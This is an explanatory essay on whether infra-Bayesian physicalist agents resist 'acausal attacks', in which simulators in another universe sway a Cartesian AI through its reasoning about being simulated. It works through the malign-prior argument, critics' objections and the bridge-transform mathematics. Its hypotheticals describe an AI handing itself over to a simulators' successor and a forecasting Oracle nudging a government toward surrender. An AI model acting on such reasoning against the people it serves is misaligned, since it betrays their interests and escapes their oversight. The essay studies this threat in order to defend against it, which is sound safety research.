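# Whether infra-Bayesian physicalist agents resist acausal attacks by simulators

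## What is claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that reason about a universe of which they are themselves a part. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as their makers intend), published it in November 2021. One of its purposes is to defend against an odd kind of manipulation. Intelligent beings in another universe might simulate an AI on Earth and feed the copy exactly the inputs that the real one receives, so that the AI cannot tell from its experience which of the two it is. The questions are whether the AI would then give extra weight to the possibility that it is the copy and, if so, whether a physicalist design would prevent this.

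Theorists call the manipulation an acausal attack because the simulators never touch our universe. They can influence the AI only through its own reasoning about who might be simulating it. One well-known class of idealised agents does seem to give such simulators a great deal of extra weight, because of how these agents measure simplicity.

### Why simple hypotheses weigh more

In this literature, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything the agent has observed so far. A Bayesian learner starts with many hypotheses and a prior, which gives each one a weight before any evidence arrives. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one again. Hypotheses that predict well therefore gain weight relative to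 those that predict badly.

Bayes' rule does not specify which prior to use. A simplicity prior follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the hypothesis's description length, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it in some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 310-bit hypothesis starts with 1/1,024 the weight of a 300-bit one.

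Evidence can make up the difference. Suppose the longer hypothesis correctly predicts ten yes-or-no outcomes with certainty, while the shorter one gives each outcome a probability of one half. The two hypotheses are then equally probable. If they instead make the same predictions, the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and the factor of 1,024 remains for as long as they agree. Simulators who copy an AI's inputs perfectly create this situation, so the argument about them becomes one about how many bits each hypothesis takes to describe.

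### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a universal method of prediction, extends the simplicity prior to all computer programs. The prior is defined using a computer that can run any program and is given random coin flips as its program. A particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L), so data that some short program can produce will come out more often than data that only long programs produce. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence, and the method predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) explains that these predictions converge to the true probabilities, with probability one, whenever some computable process generates the data.

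No computer can carry out the method behind this guarantee, even with unlimited memory and speed. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor rates at 50 per cent or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Description lengths also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters all of them by at most a constant, but for any one sequence that constant can be arbitrarily large, so bit counts in this field are rarely exact. Sterkenburg also doubts that Occam's razor contributes much to the guarantee, since convergence follows from giving every computable hypothesis some weight above zero, however the rest is shared out. The distribution of weight still matters a good deal for the problem of simulators,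 because convergence concerns the long run and the weights determine what an agent expects in the meantime.

AIXI turns this predictor into an agent. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Each candidate environment is a program q, of length ℓ(q), that computes the observations and rewards from the agent's actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives its starting weight as 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI discards the environments that contradict its history, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over those that remain. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) traces the ingredients to Epicurus (keep every hypothesis that fits the facts), Ockham (favour the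 simple ones), Bayes (update) and Richard Bellman (plan ahead). AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it, a limitation that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux. It serves instead as a reference model, and a practical approximation may well inherit any flaw it has.

### An agent that stands outside its world

AIXI is the standard example of a Cartesian agent, meaning one with a fixed boundary between itself and the world. All its hypotheses are about the actions it sends across that boundary and the observations it receives. AIXI has no hypothesis in which a falling anvil destroys the computer it runs on, because every environment it considers is a program that keeps exchanging symbols with it.

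Naturalised induction is the project of modelling induction without a Cartesian boundary between the agent and the world. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) explained that the leading models of induction do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley with which she was then associated. She says the Cartesian picture leaves out that somebody built the agent, that something existed before it, and that somebody may later modify or destroy it. We value the theory of evolution partly because it explains why we are here, whereas a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted and so has no need to explain it.

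These might look like philosophical blemishes on a tool that predicts perfectly well. The costlier consequence is what happens to description length.

### A camera and a quantum field

Physicists admire quantum field theory because a few compact equations cover an enormous range of phenomena. But a Cartesian agent whose only sense organ is a camera can't use those equations as they stand. The agent needs probabilities for the brightness of each pixel, and the equations have no terms for pixels. They describe fields that fill all of space, in which the camera is one lump of excitations among countless others.

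A usable Cartesian hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical changes. For the camera, the rule must locate the right lump of matter in space and time and specify which configurations of the field count as a bright pixel and which as a dark one. For the robot's arm, it must translate motor commands into movements of matter. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy contrasts the elegance of the physics with this translation, which she calls "something monstrous". The description length of the whole hypothesis is roughly the length of the physics plus the length of the bridge rule, and both count against the hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

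An agent can also simplify its physical laws by complicating the bridge between physics and experience, or the reverse. Bensinger's toy reasoner, Cai, lives on a grid of nine tiles and sees its four neighbours as patches of colour. One hypothesis in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* combines a uniform colour code with complicated laws about how tiles change. Another has a single simple law of change but a colour code with an exception: grey tiles to the north look black. Both fit everything Cai has seen, but they give different predictions about what comes next. Bensinger warns against limiting the bridge too little or too much. With no limit, one could explain all experience by a universe that consists of a single apricot, with each atom linked in its own elaborate way to some perception. If the limit is too strict, the agent is left with a world made up only of objects shaped just like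 its mental states.

Kosoy's favourite illustration is a towel thrown over the agent's camera, which turns every pixel black. "All pixels black" takes only a few bits to state in the language of observations, so a Cartesian agent can easily form the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until the pixels go black, when a constant of nature changes its value. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because a towel on one particular camera is extremely complicated to describe in the language of fields, and a law of nature that singled it out would be contrived. The Cartesian agent gives the hypothesis real weight because it favours hypotheses that are simple to state in terms of its own observations.

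A standard reply to worries of this kind is that a long bridge rule matters little, because the extra error it causes is limited in total. A predictor's error on each outcome is the negative logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg states the theorem that, over any run of data, the total error of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any single hypothesis in it by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. For a hypothesis of a thousand bits, the surplus is at most a thousand bits, an amount of data that a camera could supply in very little time.

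Kosoy and Appel respond to the objection in their article that data quickly eliminates hypotheses that predict badly but separates good predictors only slowly, and a gap of 500 bits between two good predictors means that their weights differ by a factor of 2^500. The theorem also limits the total error without limiting how much harm any single error may do. Both problems are most serious when the rival hypothesis is a simulation. Simulators who want influence can run a copy of the agent and write its inputs into some easily described part of their own physics. The hypothesis "I am in their simulation" then needs only a short bridge rule, and no observation counts against it as long as they copy faithfully.

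### What Kosoy and Appel proposed

The 2021 theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, earlier work by the same pair that grew out of Kosoy's research programme on the theory of learning and alignment. Infra-Bayesianism deals with agents whose hypotheses do not include their true environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents this problem as the main reason for departing from ordinary Bayesian methods. Any agent inside the universe has this problem, since it cannot hold a complete model of something larger than itself. An infra-Bayesian agent replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them and judges each course of action by the worst case in the set. Theorists use the term Knightian uncertainty for this kind of doubt, which has no single probability attached.

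Physicalism, added in 2021, changes the hypotheses so that each one describes a universe from a bird's-eye view, together with the outputs of computer programs. The agent knows its own source code, and it looks for where the universe runs that code and what inputs the code receives there. Those inputs are what the agent should expect to see if it lives in that universe. Below, "physicalist agent" means an agent of this kind, though philosophers use "physicalist" more broadly.

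Kosoy and Appel presented the theory as a formal account of naturalised induction. They hoped it would fix several defects of Cartesian agents: the added complexity of bridge rules, the towel example, the inability to reason about origins and, lastly, vulnerability to acausal attack. Marcus Ogren's restatement, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), gives the "problem of privilege", the type of case the towel illustrates, as the main motivation, and adds that the same issues arise when a Cartesian agent considers whether it is in a simulation. Ogren also points to the biggest remaining gap, which is that physicalism has no learning theory yet. No theorem limits how much a physicalist agent loses while it is still finding out which universe it inhabits, so any argument that such an agent is safe has to do without one for now.

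### Three claims of different strength

People who cite physicalism as a defence against simulators may mean any of three claims, which are easier to state with two more terms. The true hypothesis is the one in which the agent runs in the ordinary universe its makers believe in. A malign hypothesis is one in which simulators run the agent and want to change what it does.

- **The no-bridge claim:** physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rule.
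- **The lost-advantage claim:** malign hypotheses therefore no longer outweigh the true hypothesis overwhelmingly.
- **The resistance claim:** a physicalist agent therefore withstands acausal attack.

Kosoy and Appel make the no-bridge claim and the lost-advantage claim in the closing discussion of their article, but they do not make the resistance claim. They write that attacks on physicalist agents remain possible, and add only that the more even odds should allow a defence based on some consensus rule, under which the agent takes an action only if the action is acceptable under all of its more heavily weighted hypotheses.

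The three claims have different kinds of support. The no-bridge claim is nearly true by definition, because a physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and program outputs, and doesn't include the agent's observations. The claim could still mislead, because a hypothesis must somehow specify which physical events depend on which programs, and that takes bits too. When Filan asked how much work this would be, Kosoy replied that the prior allows every such pattern of dependence and that the agent uses its evidence to narrow them down. This explains how the agent might learn the pattern, but doesn't give the number of bits needed to specify it.

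No theorem in the article covers the lost-advantage claim. The claim rests on an argument about where the simulators' advantage comes from, and the size of that advantage is a guess. In the interview, Kosoy supposes that simulators might save a hundred bits on the bridge rule, which would make the malign hypothesis about 10^30 times as likely as the true one. Removing all hundred bits would make the two hypotheses equally likely, but removing only eighty would leave the malign one about a million times as likely. The claim therefore depends on whether the bridge rule accounts for nearly all of the difference in length between the two hypotheses.

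Even odds would also offer little safety. An agent that maximises expected reward can yield to a hypothesis it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance if the simulators promise or threaten something several thousand times larger than anything else at stake. So even if malign hypotheses lose their advantage, concluding that the agent resists them requires either a further premise about how it decides or a reason to think that they end up with almost no weight. Kosoy sketched a reason of the second kind to Filan. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe must come to agree, since none of them privileges its own point of view. If so, an AI would not conclude that it lives in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, concludes the opposite. She suggested that it might be possible to prove this.

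## How do simulators win over an agent that predicts its own observations?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained on his blog in 2016 how such attacks could happen. He called the Solomonoff prior malign because some of the short programs it favours compute whole universes, whose inhabitants may have reasons to distort the predictions of anyone who relies on the prior. Mark Xu restated the argument in 2020 and added rough estimates. Kosoy and Appel discussed it in their 2021 article on physicalism, where they named the two parties Kappa and Mu. Kappa is a superintelligent Cartesian AI that people on Earth have built and deployed. Mu is a superintelligent agent in another universe who wants to change what happens in ours.

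Kappa's predictions depend on what Mu would do, even if Mu's universe doesn't exist. Like AIXI, Kappa considers every program, including the one that computes Mu's universe, and Mu's actions there determine part of that program's output.

### What Mu does

A program that computes a universe can serve Kappa as a hypothesis only if it also specifies which part of that universe to read as Kappa's next observation and where to enter Kappa's actions. Appel's follow-up to the 2021 article, *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI*, describes the attack from Mu's side. Mu looks for two places in its universe that take few bits to describe, one to watch and one to write to. If the signals at the first place look like the actions of an AI that Mu would like to influence, Mu writes at the second what that AI would observe next. Watching takes Mu very little effort, since it can do other things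 until a signal seems to arrive.

Kosoy suggested to Filan that Mu might write into its equivalent of electron spins, which are close to the basic terms of its physics and far easier to specify than a camera's pixels.

To know what to write, Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and works out what the camera would register, which amounts to deriving Kappa's whole bridge rule. The translation from fields to pixels is as complicated as ever, but Mu carries it out, so the hypothesis doesn't have to state it. A simplicity prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time or the complexity of what it computes along the way. So the malign hypothesis only has to specify Mu's laws of physics and two addresses. Mu's evolution, its interest in Earth and its knowledge of Kappa's camera all follow by computation.

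Xu uses a hypothetical version of Python to explain why such a detour can be shorter than the direct route. In this version, programmers must type every letter of a command ten times, but text inside quotation marks is typed normally. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put it inside quotation marks as ordinary Python, and repeat letters only in the one command that runs it.

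Xu also guessed how few bytes it might take to specify a universe with simulators. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, takes between 6 and 96 bytes to program, depending on the language. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule about which cell to read, and arrived at about 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. The weak point is the 8 bytes, which describe a pattern on an eight-by-eight grid. Xu offers no evidence that any pattern that small produces intelligence.

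If Mu can omit the bits for the bridge rule in this way, a harmless hypothesis might do the same. It could contain an agent that wants only to predict Kappa's observations correctly and would therefore work out the bridge rule too. Appel answers that an agent with such a narrow goal probably takes more bits to specify than simple laws of physics that happen to produce ambitious agents. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which goals evolution tends to produce, and Appel does not try to count the bits.

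### The odds in bits

To use invented numbers, suppose that the laws of physics take 1,000 bits in each universe and that Kappa's bridge rule takes 500. Suppose also that the malign hypothesis needs 100 bits to specify the output channel, meaning the places in Mu's universe where the hypothesis reads Kappa's observations and enters Kappa's actions.

| | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
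| Laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Bridge rule or output channel | 500 bits | 100 bits |
| Description length | 1,500 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Starting weight | 2^(−1,500) | 2^(−1,100) |

The malign hypothesis starts out 2^400 times as probable as the true one, or about 10^120 times. Faithful copying keeps that ratio unchanged, so Kappa becomes almost certain that it lives in Mu's simulation. A consensus rule would help little, because to protect Kappa it would have to let a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−400) veto an action. With a threshold that low, a vast number of worthless hypotheses could veto everything else.

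If the saving were the hundred bits that Kosoy supposed, Kappa would be just as convinced, but Mu would have a smaller margin for penalties that the table leaves out. If Mu divides its efforts equally among a million targets, the hypothesis that it is simulating Kappa in particular becomes a million times less probable, a penalty of about 20 bits. If Mu's civilisation has only a one per cent chance of making the attempt, the penalty grows by another 7 bits. An advantage of 400 or even 100 bits easily absorbs the total of about 27 bits, but an advantage of 30 bits would nearly disappear.

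Which hypothesis is shorter matters even more than the size of the difference. Mu's laws could be longer than ours. If they took 1,800 bits, the malign hypothesis would take 1,900 and the odds would be 2^400 to 1 in favour of the true one. Mu's efforts would then affect, as Appel puts it, something like the hundredth decimal place of Kappa's probabilities. The attack needs at least one universe that has interested inhabitants and whose laws and output channel are together shorter than our laws and Kappa's bridge rule together. The equal laws in the table are a convenient but not absurd assumption, since simulators could live under our physics with a different starting state.

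Kosoy also describes the difference without numbers. Under the true hypothesis, it is a brute fact that Kappa's observations are those of this AI rather than of some other agent or a clump of dust in outer space, and encoding that fact in the hypothesis takes extra bits. Under the malign hypothesis, the fact is explained by Mu wanting to influence this AI. The comparison changes for a physicalist agent because its hypotheses leave out the bridge rule.

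### One false prediction at the right moment

So far Mu has done no harm. Filan asked Kosoy why simulators who reproduce reality exactly should count as attackers. She answered that once Kappa believes it is in the simulation, its predictions about the future depend on what it expects the simulators to do. They can reproduce reality accurately for years and then depart from it whenever they choose.

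In her example, Kappa has to decide whether to replace itself with an AI that works for the simulators. In the simulation, something wonderful happens to an AI that makes the replacement, and something horrible happens to one that refuses. Kappa works this out in advance, so it makes the replacement. Nothing wonderful then happens on Earth. The malign hypothesis definitely predicted that it would, so the hypothesis immediately loses its weight under Bayes' rule, whatever the odds were before. But by then Kappa no longer exists, and its successor has no interest in correcting the mistake.

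This story is consistent with the theorem that limits the total error of a Bayesian mixture. With the invented numbers, Kappa assigned a probability of about 2^(−400) to what actually happened, which is an error of 400 bits. Under the theorem, Kappa's total error over its whole life can exceed the true hypothesis's by up to 1,500 bits, so the disaster accounts for only about a quarter of that limit.

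Xu argues that a hypothesis that predicts well and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well. It would be longer if the change had to be written into the program. But Mu changes its behavior because of its goals, which the laws of its universe already produce, so the change adds nothing to the description length.

Predictions about actions that Kappa never takes are even safer for Mu. Filan described a version in which the simulators demand that the AI follow an exact policy and threaten terrible punishment for any deviation. Kappa complies, so it never learns that a deviation on Earth would have gone unpunished. Kosoy agreed that this is worse for agents that learn by acting, because experience cannot falsify a prediction about an action not taken. Empty threats therefore keep working for longer than empty promises, which Kappa discovers when the reward doesn't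 arrive.

Kosoy thinks restricting the AI to forecasts would not be enough, because the simulators would steer it towards whichever forecast leads people to do something irreversible in the simulators' favour.

### The Holy One and metacosmology

Mu cannot send Kappa its demands, so Kappa has to work out who might be simulating it and what they want. Kosoy calls this kind of reasoning metacosmology. It studies which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, what civilisations arise there and what they would choose to simulate. No reasoner could follow events in such a universe in detail, but Kosoy thinks a powerful one could estimate statistical features across the whole range of these universes.

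She illustrated the idea with a story in her review of Xu's restatement. Someone wakes without memories inside a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards. Creatures from an abyss are gnawing their way into the world, so the wizards have spent thirty years on a spell to summon a being of godlike intelligence, whom they call the Holy One. The spell has given the Holy One a strong desire to help her summoners. She soon understands the world's physics well enough to repair the damage easily.

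She still wonders why she is the Holy One rather than one of the wizards, a village milkmaid or some water in the sea. The laws of nature do not explain this, and as a Cartesian reasoner she wants a theory of her own observations, which depend on who she is. Through metacosmology, she discovers that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate a world like hers. They would concentrate on the Holy One's point of view and encode it in the simplest physical details they could control. The simulation hypothesis explains little about the laws of her world, but it explains very well why she is the Holy One. She concludes that the simulators are her real summoners and prepares to do what they want.

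Kosoy draws three conditions for the attack from the story:

- The agent favours simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations.
- It can reason well enough to do metacosmology.

The list does not include Solomonoff induction, and Kosoy thinks the attack would threaten any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI, including one built on a neural network. She expects every powerful agent to need some preference for simplicity. She also thinks it is dangerous to rely on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection fails as AI improves. That leaves only the Cartesian form of the hypotheses to change.

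The third condition is hard to meet, because Kappa must estimate the simulators' wishes closely enough to act on them and must also trust the estimate. One reader of the review found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95 per cent confidence. Kosoy replied that this doubt came from not knowing metacosmology, and asked the reader to imagine that it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. Such a discovery would be impressive, but it would give people on Earth much the same reason to believe in the simulators, whereas the Holy One was persuaded by a fact about her own position.

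David Matolcsi supports Kosoy's view that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the attack. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024), he imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only makes forecasts. A government in dispute with an alien civilisation asks it whether the president will approve of the decision in ten years if they go to war, and if they surrender. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. However, the Oracle reasons that simulations of such pivotal moments take few resources to run and are probably numerous, so it is probably in one. It also estimates that the typical simulator has values closer to the aliens' than to humans'. Such simulators would show it a disappointed president after a war and a contented one after a surrender, so it forecasts that the president will approve of surrender.

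In Matolcsi's version, the number of copies favors the simulators, whereas in Mu's case short descriptions do. This makes the danger more general, but it also means simulators may have an advantage that does not come from bridge rules.

### The towel again

A Cartesian agent gives its own viewpoint special importance even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The towel over the camera is a small example, and we can also count the complexity that hypothesis adds. Suppose the constant is the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. Kappa's bridge rule already defines the pixels, so the exception only has to mention blackness and give the new value. Filan remarked that the new value could even be a simpler number than the real one.

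If the exception took ten bits (another invented figure), Kappa would think it about a thousandth as likely as ordinary physics. Many other exceptions of similar length would compete with it, and their weights add up. The same exception would take about 500 bits in the language of fields, with the bridge rule from the earlier example, and would have practically no weight.

Mu deliberately exploits this asymmetry in the attack. Under the towel hypothesis, events at one camera can change a law of nature, and under the malign hypothesis, a civilisation has arranged part of its universe around one AI's inputs. Both can be stated briefly because the agent's hypotheses start from what the agent sees. The towel hypothesis is usually easier to rule out, since someone can cover the camera and measure the constant afterwards. But an agent that feared the result and kept its camera uncovered would never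 find out, leaving it in the same position as Kappa under a threat.

### Doubts about the attack

Several critics doubt that simulators could do all this even to a Cartesian agent. Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) questions whether Mu could know where to write. Cohen pictures the program as a machine that runs a universe on its work tapes and prints to a separate output tape. Nothing on the work tapes depends on the output tape, so the universe's inhabitants cannot observe what the machine prints or test any theory about it. A place that looks special to them is no more likely than any other to affect the output.

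In the discussion of Cohen's article, Christiano granted that simulators would never learn whether they had succeeded, but pointed out that the true hypothesis has the same difficulty in a worse form. It needs an output rule that happens to pick out one camera, which somebody built without any thought for output rules. A civilisation that is trying to be read can write the same message in many conspicuous ways at once, such as in particle collisions of unprecedented energy, clumps of matter the size of stars, or a quadrillion cameras. Christiano expects far more of the possible output rules to read one of these than to read a given camera on Earth. He conceded that the camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when there is less else to read. Comparing the shares of output rules that read each does seem to be the right approach, although neither writer calculated them.

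The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem, about computation. Simulators can influence the Solomonoff prior, but nobody in a computable universe can run it, so Mu cannot simulate an agent that uses it or foresee how it will be used. Mu could simulate agents that use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly. A program that must compute a universe, wait for life to evolve and then simulate another world is extremely slow, so on this view simulators cannot influence the substitute.

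One commenter answered that foresight doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel that advises a government can guess how ministers will weigh the advice without simulating the government. Kosoy has made the same point about Kappa, which only reasons about what someone like Mu would do and doesn't run Mu's universe. This answers the objection that the attack is impossible, but it also makes the result depend on how well the two parties can guess at each other from general principles, which the bit count doesn't include.

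A reader of Appel's summary objected that there are "too many pigeons and not enough holes". There are vastly more complicated universes than simple ones, so most agents in complicated universes cannot be the target of a simple one. Appel had already accepted much of this, and relied on the idea that a world about to run a powerful AI would attract unusual attention.

Matolcsi thinks the Oracle's users made a mistake by asking for probabilities. A decision in the real world may settle the future of a large part of the universe, whereas a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects only what the simulators have set aside for it. Someone who weighs outcomes by their importance will mostly act as if the world is real, even if they think it probably isn't. This advice is sensible when the odds of being in a simulation are moderate, but at odds of 2^400 to 1, the real stakes would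 have to be about 10^120 times larger than the simulated ones to outweigh those odds. The advice also helps less if an AI is still learning its values from the people around it, because simulators can tamper with the people it sees.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth partly accepts the argument. He had thought that the Solomonoff prior was simply correct, so if it gave weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should too, and there was no attack. Conversations at a conference, including with Kosoy, persuaded him that the prior makes a real mistake because it doesn't assume that it is running on a computer. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, yet Solomonoff induction assigns a low probability to its data coming from inside a robot rather than inside a star. A hypothesis about simulators who care only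 about decision-makers makes this much less improbable, and so gains weight that it does not deserve.

Wyeth still doubts that the gain is large enough. The simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life must appear there fairly early, because a very late date can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care about universes they can never reach, have a great deal of computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival simulators. The target has to be able to reason about them. The hypothesis that simulators interfere at important moments also loses weight each time such a moment passes without interference. Wyeth expects this loss to be slow, so fear of interference could affect decisions for many years. He guesses that the Solomonoff prior is probably not malign in practice, though he no longer finds an obvious flaw in the logic.

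## How does a physicalist agent find itself in the world?

A physicalist hypothesis contains no bridge rule, so the agent needs another way to connect the hypothesis with what it sees. Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform, which determines from a hypothesis which programs the universe runs. The agent can then look for its own program among them.

### Sets of distributions and their worst cases

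Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an infra-Bayesian agent knows only that at most 25 are red. The agent represents this Knightian uncertainty by the set of all distributions in which the probability of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25. It judges a bet by its highest expected loss across this set. A bet that loses 8 dollars if the ball is red has a worst-case expected loss of 2 dollars. A bet that loses 3 dollars if the ball is black has a worst-case expected loss of 3 dollars, because there may be no red balls, so the agent prefers the first bet.

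Filan asked Kosoy why the agent should not average over the set. She gave the example of an agent that sees one bit a day and has good hypotheses about the even days but none about the odd ones. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when two thirds of them are zeros, its hypotheses will gain and lose weight for the wrong reasons, and it may never reach correct beliefs even about the even days. An agent that keeps the whole set avoids this problem. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no higher than the worst case it planned for.

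The 2021 theory replaces distributions with slightly more general objects. A contribution gives each possibility a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most one, whereas those of a probability distribution add up to exactly one. An ultracontribution is a set of contributions that includes its own limit points, every mixture of its members, and every contribution that results from lowering a member's weights. If Θ is such a set and f assigns a loss to each possibility, the expected loss is the maximum over the members:

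Θ(f) = max { θ(f) : θ ∈ Θ }

Lowering the weights never increases this maximum when losses are zero or more, so the additional members don't change it. They are useful when the agent supposes something, for example that a program outputs 0. The agent then keeps only the contributions that give no weight to any other output, and the weights in such a contribution may add up to less than one.

### Computational universes and physical states

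A computational universe is an assignment of an output to every program under consideration. For three programs that each output one bit, there are 2³ = 8 computational universes. Only one of the eight is correct, and an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all computational universes and assume it is finite.

Some programs never halt and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel worried about this at first but then realised it makes no difference. Every computational universe can assign such a program an invented output, because no observation will ever contradict it.

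The physical side of a hypothesis is a set of possible physical states, written Φ. A state can be an entire history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

A physicalist hypothesis, written Θ, is an ultracontribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It must include at least one complete probability distribution. Because it covers pairs, the hypothesis can link computations to physics. For example, someone who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the result or what number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will match. Without such links, the agent could not tell from the hypothesis which programs are running.

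### When does a universe run a program?

Kosoy's answer is to compare what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world in two counterfactuals, one where a program outputs 0 and one where it outputs 1. If the two predictions have no possible state in common, the universe is certainly running the program. If they are the same, the universe isn't running the program, or at least nobody can be sure that it is. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap limits how probable it can be that the program is not running.

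By this test, a universe can run a program without containing anything that looks like a computer. For example, it runs the program if a person works out the program's output on paper and then acts on the answer, because the physical world then depends on that output.

The bridge transform formalizes the comparison. It takes a belief about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that physics leaves open. With two programs that each output one bit, there are four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If physics fixes only that the first program outputs 0, then α = {00, 01}. If α has a single member, the universe runs both programs, and if α has all four, it may run neither. If α = {00, 11}, physics fixes that the two outputs agree but not what they are.

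A contribution θ over such triples belongs to the transform, written Br(Θ), if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever θ gives weight to a triple, y is a member of α.
2. Take any rule s that replaces computational universes with others. Apply s to y, leave α and x alone, delete the weight wherever s(y) falls outside α, and then ignore α. The result must be a contribution that Θ already contains.

The first condition says that a program cannot output 1 when physics has fixed its output as 0. The second condition prevents θ from leaving an output open when the physical world depends on it. If an output is open, we should be able to change it without changing the physical state, and the original hypothesis should still allow the resulting combination.

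The computer screen example illustrates the second condition. Suppose the program outputs 0 and the screen shows 0. If physics did not determine the output, the hypothesis would also have to allow the program to output 1 while the screen shows 0. The hypothesis excludes that combination, so α must be {0}. If the screen were broken and stayed blank in either case, the hypothesis would allow both outputs with a blank screen, and the output could remain undetermined.

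Neither condition stops α from being smaller than necessary. A contribution in which physics fixes every output always passes, so one can use the transform to show that a universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description of the world might reveal a dependence that a coarser one omits. This asymmetry also leads to the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's loss never rise when more computations are realised.

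### One program and a lamp

Kosoy and Appel work out the simplest case, with one program and two possible outputs, in Proposition 2.6 of their article. Suppose the physical world consists of a lamp that is either on or off. If the program outputs 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.7. If it outputs 1, the lamp is on with probability 0.2. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

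The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. According to the proposition, the transform allows the program to be unrealised with probability at most one minus this distance, which is also 0.5. The following contribution reaches that limit when the output is 0.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
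|---|---|---|
| Physics fixes the output as 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Physics leaves the output open | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The contribution meets the first condition because the output is 0 in both rows and neither row excludes 0. To test the second condition, we change the output from 0 to 1. The top row disappears because it excludes 1. The bottom row leaves weights of 0.2 for "output 1, lamp on" and 0.3 for "output 1, lamp off". The hypothesis allows up to 0.2 and 0.8 for these, so the contribution meets the second condition too.

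The bottom row can't take any more weight. If 0.3 of the "lamp on" weight were open, the same swap would give 0.3 to "output 1, lamp on", where the hypothesis allows only 0.2. The "lamp off" column can't supply more either, since all its weight is already open. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves the general result in the same way. It constructs this contribution for any two distributions, then shows that the open weight on each physical outcome can't exceed the smaller of the two probabilities.

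We can also interpret the numbers causally. Half of the time, the lamp is on with probability 0.4, whatever the program outputs. The other half of the time, the output determines the lamp's state, with 0 turning it on and 1 turning it off. The lamp is then on with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the output is 1, as required. A related proposition shows that no causal model of this kind can reproduce the two distributions if the output determines the lamp's state less than half of the time.

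### Why one probability distribution is not enough

If the agent puts a probability on the program's output, as an ordinary Bayesian would, the bridge transform stops being informative. Suppose that the lamp ignores the program and that the agent gives each output a probability of one half. The natural conclusion is that nothing in this world runs the program. But if all the weight is on "open", swapping every 1 for a 0 gives output 0 a probability of one. The hypothesis gives it only one half, so the contribution fails. The only complete probability distributions that pass are those in which physics fixes the output, so the program counts as running even though this world has nothing to do with it.

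Certainty has the same effect. No hypothesis leaves the value of 2 + 2 open, so the transform treats every universe as one that computes it. Knightian uncertainty avoids the problem because the agent's set of distributions already includes some that put all their weight on output 0 and others that put it all on output 1. Swapping the outputs therefore gives a distribution that is still in the set, unless the new output is inconsistent with the physical world.

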